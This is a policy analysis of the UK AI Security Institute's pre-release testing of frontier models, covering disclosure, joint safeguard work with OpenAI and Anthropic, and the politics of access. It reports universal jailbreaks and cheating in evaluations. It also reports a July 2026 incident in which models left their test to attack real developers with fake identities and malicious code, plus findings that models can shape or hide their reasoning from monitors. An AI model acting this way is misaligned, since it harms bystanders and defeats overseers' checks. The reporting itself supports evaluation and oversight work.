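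Publishing test results can also spread dangerous knowledge. If testers find that a model can help with a particular step in making a biological weapon, a detailed public report would show criminals which model to use and what to ask it.

Weaknesses in safeguards raise a similar difficulty until the company fixes them. In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, known as universal jailbreaks. AISI said the technique worked against the best-defended systems. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker and give it time to respond before they publish. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far that practice could work for AI safeguards.

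Some of these reasons last longer than others. A launch date is no longer secret once the model launches, and a weakness is much less dangerous once the company has fixed it, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous indefinitely. There is therefore often good reason to delay a report, but permanent secrecy is justified for much less of the material, and rarely for the fact that AISI tested a certain model on certain dates.

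Anonymity mainly disadvantages people who have to choose or supervise these products. Before AISI began to name models regularly, Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations, against 22 models that AISI had tested anonymously. Testers had made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of those 22 or get them to perform illicit tasks. Every model was vulnerable, and the testers identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. A hospital choosing between two models could learn that both had weaknesses, but not which was worse. Anonymity also shields the company with the weakest safeguards from customer pressure and prevents outside researchers from checking AISI's work.

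The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI, which is part of a government department, so anyone can ask it for documents. But the Act has exemptions for information that someone else supplied in confidence, for trade secrets and other commercially sensitive material, and for national security. AISI and the companies keep results private on nearly the same grounds, and Narayan has given MPs similar reasons for declining to discuss individual companies. For the commercial and national security exemptions, officials have to weigh the public interest in disclosure, so a requester can argue that it favours release.

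### How findings reach the public

AISI has published its findings in several forms since 2024, and they differ a good deal in how much the company controls.

AISI controlled the wording and timing of its first colour-coded results in May 2024 because the models were already public and no company's launch plans were at stake. AISI (2024) reported, for instance, that the most capable models solved more than half of a set of hacking exercises meant for high school students.

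Later that year AISI named models for the first time, in two reports it wrote with its American counterpart. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024, and the report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December. The two governments shared control of the wording. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, four weeks afterwards in the case of Claude.

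A company's system card is faster, since it usually appears with the model, but the company controls the wording and the timing. It decides how much space to give AISI's work and whether to mention a weakness it has since fixed. AISI has sometimes relied on company publications outside system cards too. When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in September 2025 about the flaws that AISI and CAISI had helped them find and fix, AISI published a short post that sent readers to the companies' websites for the details. Those accounts may well have been accurate, but the companies had the most to gain from describing a fault as fixed.

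By the end of 2025 AISI was publishing its own results sooner. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* came out on 26 November, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, and covered a pre-release snapshot of that model and two released Anthropic models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) set out the methods the following April.

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 took the opposite approach and combined two years of evaluations into general findings about what AI systems can do. AISI controls the wording and timing of a report like this and can publish aggregate results without exposing any one company. However, aggregate results cannot help anyone judge a particular model, and the report arrives too late to influence a particular release.

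In 2026 reports on named models became common. AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. It published a joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI in July, and one of GPT-6 Astra in September. In July it also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI plainly chose the wording of some of these reports itself, since no company would title a post about its new model *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*.

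AISI has less control over timing. A report on an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists, so in practice AISI has to wait for the company to launch it. It is also unclear how AISI chooses which models to write about. Only a fraction of those it has tested have had their own report. The closed models named in the titles and summaries on its blog up to late October 2026 all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Google DeepMind signed the most generous memorandum. Outsiders can't tell whether Google insists on stricter confidentiality or AISI found little worth reporting.

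### The July 2026 incident

In the last week of July 2026, models that AISI was testing tried to attack real people. AISI then had to decide how much to disclose about two companies it depends on, and about its own mistakes.

The exercise compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in tests of this kind.

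On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff checked the model's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They declared an incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody at AISI had noticed it for about three days.

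In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found models acting outside the limits of the test against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that they were not separate incidents and came mainly from one long line of activity by one agent.

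In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into software that other people use, and invented identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

#### What AISI disclosed

AISI released a public account and a 35-page technical report on 4 August, a week after the alert, naming both models and both companies. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* called the technical report "admirably thorough".

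AISI was frank about its own mistakes. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had no monitoring designed for watching the test as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. Nobody had told the models to keep away from real people. In a number of runs, staff had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared to the model to be solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI did not treat these setup errors as a full excuse, because in some runs the model misbehaved despite having everything it needed to solve the task properly.

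Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, and worked with it to remove what the models had left behind and warn the users the models had contacted. It also asked METR for an independent review. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had already searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. AISI promised live monitoring and finer controls on internet access, and gave an update on its security changes on 1 October.

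The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that commentators had wondered whether this and similar incidents were stunts to show off the new models' power. Little evidence supports that in AISI's case, since parts of the report reflect badly on AISI. But the suspicion does show that a dangerous ability can serve as advertising, so it is hard to know how much a company minds a report like this.

#### How Anthropic responded

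Anthropic did not contest the findings. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable AI agents safely. It looked forward to learning more with AISI while making its own inquiries. It suited Anthropic to emphasize how models are tested rather than how this model had behaved, but AISI's admissions gave it good reason to do so.

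At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed the British incident alongside three that the company had disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic said that a misconfiguration had given its models internet access in those three cases, whereas AISI had given Mythos 5 access on purpose. Anthropic later reported that its search of roughly 141,000 test records had missed some, and that these contained a fourth incident.

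The fullest response came on 23 October, when AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and that these actions had affected real people and organisations. It also noted that AISI no longer enabled internet access by default.

AISI's investigation was more critical of the model than its August report. In August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario. To investigate this, Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from there,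 this time with simulated tools and no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Mythos 5 often argued on bad grounds that its targets were simulated, more than any other model the researchers tested. This made it less likely that the model had made an honest mistake in July.

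Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they acknowledged that real people would suffer. The result depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked only whether the target was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Of the seven models, only Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better, and that the two possible explanations were improved training and awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that part of the improvement might come from Opus 5.5 suspecting a test, which is the less reassuring explanation for anyone planning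 to use it. AISI and Anthropic had shared and discussed their findings throughout, so Anthropic presumably knew what AISI was going to write and either could not remove that explanation or chose not to.

#### How good a test this was

AISI's report on the July incident does not show that it can publish whatever it finds. AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because the models had left traces on a public website and AISI needed to contact GitHub and the people affected. Mythos 5 was already in use by invited customers, so the report did not threaten a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both disclosed incidents of their own in the preceding two weeks, which made one more announcement less damaging.

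A harder case would be one where only AISI and the developer know about a serious weakness in a model due for release within days. If the developer wanted to keep it secret and AISI gave in, nobody else would find out.

Still, AISI named a leading company's model as the worst offender within a week, and published a more critical study less than three months later. Anthropic kept cooperating in the meantime. For the October study, AISI had the full chain of thought of every model it analysed, including Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and ran them all with their cyber classifiers off. AISI has also arranged to give the incident records to METR, which neither built the model nor ran the test, for its review.

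## What companies gain from the testing itself

A company that opens its models to AISI most directly gains a list of faults it can fix before criminals find them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how they had changed their safeguards after attacks by British testers, and OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 models describe more cases. It is hard to tell how much of this help the companies could have got elsewhere, since they also employ their own testers and bring in private ones. There appears to be no public record of an AISI finding that delayed or stopped a release.

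### What a government tester can offer

In its 2023 founding paper for the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants its model to refuse dangerous questions about nuclear weapons has to know which questions are dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the clearest example of a government helping with this, a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and early data suggested that it worked well.

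AISI's contribution of this kind is less visible. Anthropic and OpenAI have both praised the national security expertise of their British and American testers, but neither has given an example of secret knowledge improving a British test, though such an example might be secret too. The 2023 compromise also keeps classified information out of the testers' prompts, so secret knowledge can only guide which topics they choose and how they mark the answers.

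AISI also has many skilled attackers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. Some members specialise in breaking machine-learning systems and others in biology or computer security. The companies employ such specialists too, and AISI recruits from those companies, so a company mostly gains extra attackers who did not build the defences they are attacking.

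That distance also helps in designing tests, because someone who builds both a safeguard and its test can easily overlook the same weakness twice. AISI wrote its own test of cheating, ImpossibleMLEBench, which gives a model machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores and records what it does. Anthropic has also credited AISI and CAISI with questioning its assumptions about how much evidence it needed, how it monitored models in use and how quickly it could respond to a problem.

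Finally, AISI tests models from several competing companies. A company can attack a rival's public product, but it can't test the rival's unreleased model or switch off its safeguards. AISI reported in its Frontier AI Trends Report that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but some were much harder to break than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. A company that learned it had the weaker model would know that much better protection was possible.

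It is unclear how much of this comparison reaches the companies. The 2023 founding paper suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary" between firms, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which is one way to share general advice without exposing any one company. But each company expects AISI to keep its secrets from the others, so AISI usually has to withhold the details that would help a rival most.

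### The joint safeguard work of 2025

The best evidence of what companies gain comes from the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 of their work with the two governments' testers. In an accompanying post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

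#### OpenAI

In May 2025, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by trying to get past them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (which operates a computer for its user) in July and GPT-5 in August, and was not tied to any one launch.

OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal rules on which biological requests to block. It also let them read the chain of thought of its monitors, the models that check conversations for danger. OpenAI could turn off individual protections so AISI could attack the rest separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

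In each round of testing, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of its system to follow up on AISI's findings. Over those months, AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

OpenAI's repairs included engineering changes to the product, corrections to how it enforced its policies, and further training for the classifiers. AISI had found universal jailbreaks that defeated the monitors, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. Testing the whole product also exposed gaps in its configuration that could let harmful material in or out without the moderation system detecting it. OpenAI said this part of the testing had been especially useful. Testing only the model would likely miss such faults, since they come from how the parts of a product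 fit together.

By OpenAI's account, AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. Near the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack that evaded the whole system, and they set off many moderation flags while looking for it. An ordinary user who did that would probably lose the account before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers. This access helped them find faults faster, though some of those faults would have been much harder for a real criminal to discover.

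#### Anthropic

Anthropic worked with AISI and CAISI on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and preventing jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that each institute evaluated several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testing continued after deployment.

The testers received models with every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to better-protected ones. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of how its safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, detailed rules on prohibited requests and live classifier scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily during critical periods.

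Anthropic described five kinds of weakness. Some attacks misled the classifiers about the context of a request, others disguised harmful text, and one used an automated system to refine a weak jailbreak until it was effective. Anthropic patched the faults that involved misleading context and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, the largest change either company described. It was still using the automated jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account.

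#### Who deserves the credit

Anthropic's account does not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's, so outsiders can't tell whether British testers prompted that restructuring. OpenAI's account does separate them, and it credits its most dramatic example to the American testers alone. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the product was using. Attacks that combined these flaws with a second type of attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

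Both governments have claimed credit for the improvements. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, attributed them to CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". Who deserves the credit matters to anyone asking what a company would lose by working only with CAISI, though it may not matter much to companies themselves.

### How many vulnerabilities

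Official totals for the vulnerabilities found are vague. Beaumont wrote in December 2025 that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new ways to achieve universal jailbreaks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's annual report for 2025-26, also write that evaluations before deployment found dozens. In that report, DSIT (2026) also said that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", but did not give their terms. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified a "large number" of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release.

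These statements probably describe much of the same work, so adding their totals together would risk double counting. The totals are also hard to turn into a measure of value because they don't distinguish serious faults from trivial ones. A single report can cover several faults, and one universal jailbreak can let through thousands of harmful requests, while another fault may affect only one setting. The figure of 62,000 harmful behaviours, from the separate study of 22 anonymous models, counts successful attacks, and the number of underlying weaknesses could be far smaller.

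Narayan's answer also leaves out some of the timing. Anthropic said that government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, so users may have had access to some models with those weaknesses, though fixing them after release is still useful.

### What happened with the 2026 models

By the end of the 2025 accounts, the safeguards had become hard to break. In 2026 AISI tested safeguards against cyber attacks, and these were much easier to break.

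Testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response. AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards because of a configuration problem, as Maynard pointed out in July.

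OpenAI's next family of models went through several rounds of attack and repair. The system card, *GPT-5.6*, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and that the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

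Cyber misuse may be harder to block than biological misuse, because defenders and attackers need much of the same help and OpenAI permits a good deal of security work. Its own measurements fit this explanation. On a set of difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological material but only 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. A company that cannot fix the problem can still learn from AISI's attacks that repairing jailbreaks one at a time is not working, and that it should rely more on other measures, such as banning accounts or checking who its users are.

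OpenAI also learned about its models' own behaviour from AISI's tests. AISI found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but the model attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in cyber evaluations, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. AISI also compared ways of monitoring the model for hidden misbehaviour, and found that monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning. Companies can use that result to decide what to log and what to let their monitors read.

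Reading the reasoning had become less dependable for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's finding that the model could follow instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93% of samples, up from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor, though AISI did not test whether Astra did so. AISI also found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, which could disable any monitor that depended on them.

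OpenAI's own tests had also shown that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, so on that point AISI mostly confirmed what OpenAI had found. Because testing time was limited, AISI could not complete its planned tests of how well monitors work when the model acts over many steps. Those tests would have been more useful to OpenAI because they are closer to how people use the model.

### What companies can get elsewhere

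AISI does a small part of the testing that a leading company arranges. During the 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also ran three other testing campaigns, totalling more than 5,000 hours. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks. Four private organisations also attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI said it had fixed everything they found before launch.

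Outside researchers without government backing can also find serious jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research in which one of its writers combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A competent private team could probably have made some of AISI's discoveries.

But the GPT-5.6 results suggest that AISI's testing added something. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after repairs it succeeded on none. AISI's testers found working universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI helped them by letting them read its monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' decisions as they worked. The four private organisations had similar access, but OpenAI did not disclose how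 many jailbreaks they found or whether AISI's were different. Some of AISI's rounds may also have come before OpenAI's own repairs. The comparison is therefore better evidence for using several independent attackers than for ranking them.

Private firms can do work similar to AISI's. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. It reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some successes involved previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. SecureBio, a biological risk specialist, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the earlier model.

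Other evaluators concentrate on how models behave when they act on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. METR tried to measure how long a software task the same model could complete, but it detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result robust. METR, a non-profit, published its own full report, so it can also tell the public things a company might prefer to leave out. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, CAISI and METR as outside organisations that have tested the company's models.

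| Tester | Knowledge | Cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows most about the model and its safeguards; no state secrets of its own | Company pays for staff and computing power | Lowest, since it works for the company that wants to launch | Can start during development and repeat tests at will |
| AISI | Can draw on state secrets and experience of rival models | Taxpayers fund it; company supplies access and engineers' time | No commercial stake, but needs the company's permission to test | Some jailbreaks within hours; deeper tests may not fit the window |
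| Private firms such as Irregular and Apollo Research | Deep skill in particular fields; some know the company's systems from earlier launches | Presumably a fee; prices not public | May want the company's future business | Depends on the contract; four organisations had over a month on GPT-5.6 |
| METR | Specialises in what models can do autonomously | Terms with companies not fully public | Publishes its own reports, but Anthropic could veto one review | Depends on access |

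In-house teams are faster, know the system better, and can test far more widely. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks, while the four private organisations found none that met the company's criteria for a serious one. But in-house testers are the least independent, and a company that relied on them alone would have nobody outside to question its judgement. Private firms reduce that problem, although they may be reluctant to upset a customer. AISI has no customers to lose, but it could lose its access to the models.

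AISI looks like a bargain for the companies. DSIT counted £240 million for AISI within its four-year research budget, and a comparable team would be expensive for a company to build. According to Anthropic, public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a fault, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge. This supports having a long relationship with a few experts, though they needn't work for a government.

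AISI's access to government knowledge and its view of several competitors' models are much harder to replace, because no private tester can buy access to government secrets and rivals have little reason to open their unreleased models to one another. But most of the documented gains come from breaking safeguards, the work for which companies have the most alternatives to AISI. Judging by what companies have published, AISI is mainly useful to them as an extra skilled attacker with unusually good access, though it may be giving them help in secret that is harder to get elsewhere.

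### Whether a finding has changed a release

To show that an AISI finding changed a release, a company would ideally disclose what it had planned to launch and when, what AISI reported, and what it changed in response. AISI could then test the final version to check that the fix worked. Third-party evidence would also help, because the company has reason to exaggerate its responsiveness and AISI its influence.

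There is fairly good evidence that testing led companies to change their safeguards. OpenAI's testers and engineers went through rounds of attack and repair before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out, so the public probably received better-protected products than it would have otherwise. Anthropic describes similar changes to its classifiers. Neither company can show that it would have missed the same faults without AISI, but finding a universal jailbreak weeks before a launch is a real benefit even if the company would have found it later.

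Companies can also reuse the attacks found in testing to check later models. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and the previously reported cyber attacks no longer produced serious results. OpenAI did not say who had reported each one, but if AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 were among them, AISI's work had become part of OpenAI's routine checks. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra covers its own searches and testing by SecureBio and the four private organisations. It includes no AISI attack on the safeguards, so it does not show whether AISI would have broken them again.

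There is much less evidence that a finding changed a decision to release a model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that testing "helps companies make risk‑aware deployment decisions", but that could be true even if every model had launched on its original date. No company appears to have publicly attributed a delay, cancellation or restricted launch to AISI.

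A company can also release a model despite AISI's findings, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. AISI had broken the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing and expected to be able to do so again, but OpenAI judged them sufficient for general release. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find and to catch the people looking for them. It also argued that wide access to such models was currently helping defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's safety advisers had a fuller internal report on the safeguards, but the company withheld parts of it from the public because they could be useful to attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight AISI's findings carried.

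## What companies gain in politics, reputation and business

Companies can get much of their jailbreak testing elsewhere, so they may have other reasons for giving AISI access to their models. Working with a government tester can make a company look responsible. It may also keep ministers friendly while they decide whether to legislate, and help the company win business in Britain. The reputational benefit is the easiest to document, because companies openly use AISI's name. The case that access has led to lighter regulation is much weaker and relies mostly on timing.

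### AISI's name in company announcements

When Microsoft announced its British and American agreements in May 2026, it was unusually open about wanting public trust. It said the agreements mattered because testing is "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". It also gave a practical reason: some tests need national security expertise that only institutions such as AISI and CAISI have. Both motives may be genuine, but Microsoft could start to gain trust on the day of the announcement, before AISI had tested anything under the new agreement.

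Anthropic has mentioned AISI in a commercial announcement. After DSIT chose the company to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, Anthropic said the project "puts safety first". It said it was still working closely with AISI to test its models, and that the resulting safeguards "inform how Claude is deployed in the public sector and beyond". A reader could easily conclude that AISI had checked the assistant itself, but Anthropic did not claim this.

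Isaac and Larter called Google DeepMind's research partnership with AISI "an important part of our broader collaboration with the UK government". A companion post, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), presented that collaboration as a "blueprint for other countries". Other governments are also potential customers, and a company that can point to a satisfied British government probably finds it easier to deal with them.

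System cards are less flattering. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra included unfavourable AISI findings. But a customer who learns only that a government body tested the model is reassured without knowing what it found.

AISI has tried to prevent this misunderstanding by insisting that its tests are not safety certificates. Ilott and Leung also explained that AISI cannot publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. A company can therefore advertise a test whose results the public will never see, which may give it credibility it has not earned. The test may have been short, or the testers may have had a different version of the model. The test may also have come after the release, as AISI's checks on Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though Google did not mention this when it cited them.

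The main reply is that disclosure is better than silence. If companies stopped mentioning AISI, outsiders would not know which models to ask about and would lose the unflattering findings in the system cards. The parliamentarians who criticised Google seem to have agreed, since they asked it to name its government testers and give the dates. This argument is a good defence of a system card that describes what AISI tested and found, but a weak defence of a press release that mentions AISI without giving results, dates or the model version.

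It is hard to say how much a company benefits from AISI's endorsement. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House had by then asked companies to hold models back, so Anthropic's choice was not a free one. Still, the prospect of losing AISI's endorsement was evidently not enough to make Anthropic resist the request.

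### Access and the postponed law

A company that cooperates voluntarily gives ministers a reason not to compel it. Some observers suspected from the start that this was part of the deal. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (June 2023) warned that, without a legal framework, the companies could influence safety policy to suit their own technology.

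But the promise of access cannot explain why Britain had no AI law in 2023. That March, two months before the Downing Street meeting, the government had published a white paper proposing flexible principles, applied by existing regulators, instead of fixed laws.

Labour, which won the 2024 election, favoured legislation instead. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Kyle promising to put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and to require frontier companies to release their safety data. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing too, which they called a "critical step" towards the power and independence it needed.

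The plan then faded. According to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026), Narayan was arguing by March 2026 that AISI needed no additional statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. At Labour's conference that autumn, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory testing.

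| Year | Access | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three companies promise "early or priority access" in June; ten join the Bletchley statement in November | White paper in March proposes no fixed AI laws |
| 2024 | AISI tests at least three models before release | In November, the government plans to put AISI on a statutory footing |
| 2025 | Memoranda with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December | No law on access to frontier models |
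| 2026 | Microsoft partnership in May; White House interrupts access in September | Narayan sees no need for more powers in March; Reynolds rejects mandatory testing in December |

The number of companies known to have given early access rose from one to three in 2024, the year Labour came to power promising a law. Companies may have wanted to show that voluntary testing worked before Parliament could replace it. But AISI was also getting better at testing, and Britain and the United States had agreed to make their tests compatible, so access might well have improved anyway.

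The memoranda of 2025 fit the suspicion better, since the government signed all three while its promised law failed to appear, but there are several other explanations for the delay. The government announced the Anthropic memorandum and AISI's new name together, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the institute's new direction as part of an effort to align with the Trump administration. US Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June, the academics Jirotka and Grieman (2025) suggested that the government was hesitating because it feared "hobbling a potential cash cow". Hersey found that by 2026 ministers cared more about economic growth and Britain having its own AI capabilities than about safety.

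Narayan himself gave a different explanation at the conference, arguing that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position", since copyright owners generally have to sue to enforce their rights. Even if Narayan was right, his argument is about models built in Britain, and most of the models AISI tests come from American companies.

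Any of these could explain the delay even if no company had ever let AISI test a model. Cooperation and the absence of a law have coincided since 2025, but the dates can't establish that one caused the other.

Reynolds came closest to connecting them when he warned that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He was apparently talking about access to advanced AI in general, which matters far more to the economy than AISI's early look at new models. But his warning suggests that ministers' fear of losing companies' products may influence policy more than gratitude for their cooperation does. A company would have that influence without making a threat, even if it had never worked with AISI.

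### Business in the same documents

The economic plans that fill most of the three 2025 memoranda differ from company to company.

Under DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic, the two sides are to explore how AI could improve online access to government information and services. They also intend to look at AI supply chains, support for start-ups and universities, and how Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, could inform policy.

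OpenAI's memorandum sets out more ambitious plans for adoption. DSIT and OpenAI are to identify uses for advanced AI throughout government and the private sector, possibly including justice, defence and education. OpenAI will also help look for ways to deliver the government's infrastructure plans, and may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas ministers have chosen for data centres.

Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and support for automated laboratories. British scientists are to get priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA. The memorandum creates no financial commitments, and both sides say they do not intend to do anything that could cause a conflict of interest in later purchasing.

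None of the memoranda makes business conditional on cooperation with AISI. However, until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of DSIT, the department that negotiated these economic plans. A company that refused to let AISI test its models would have disappointed the same ministers it hoped to work with on public services. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has weakened that connection, at least formally.

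#### Contracts and offices

The clearest case of business following a memorandum is Anthropic's work on the GOV.UK assistant. Anthropic described the project as "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. The assistant will first help people look for jobs, giving them career advice and directing them to training and support. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself.

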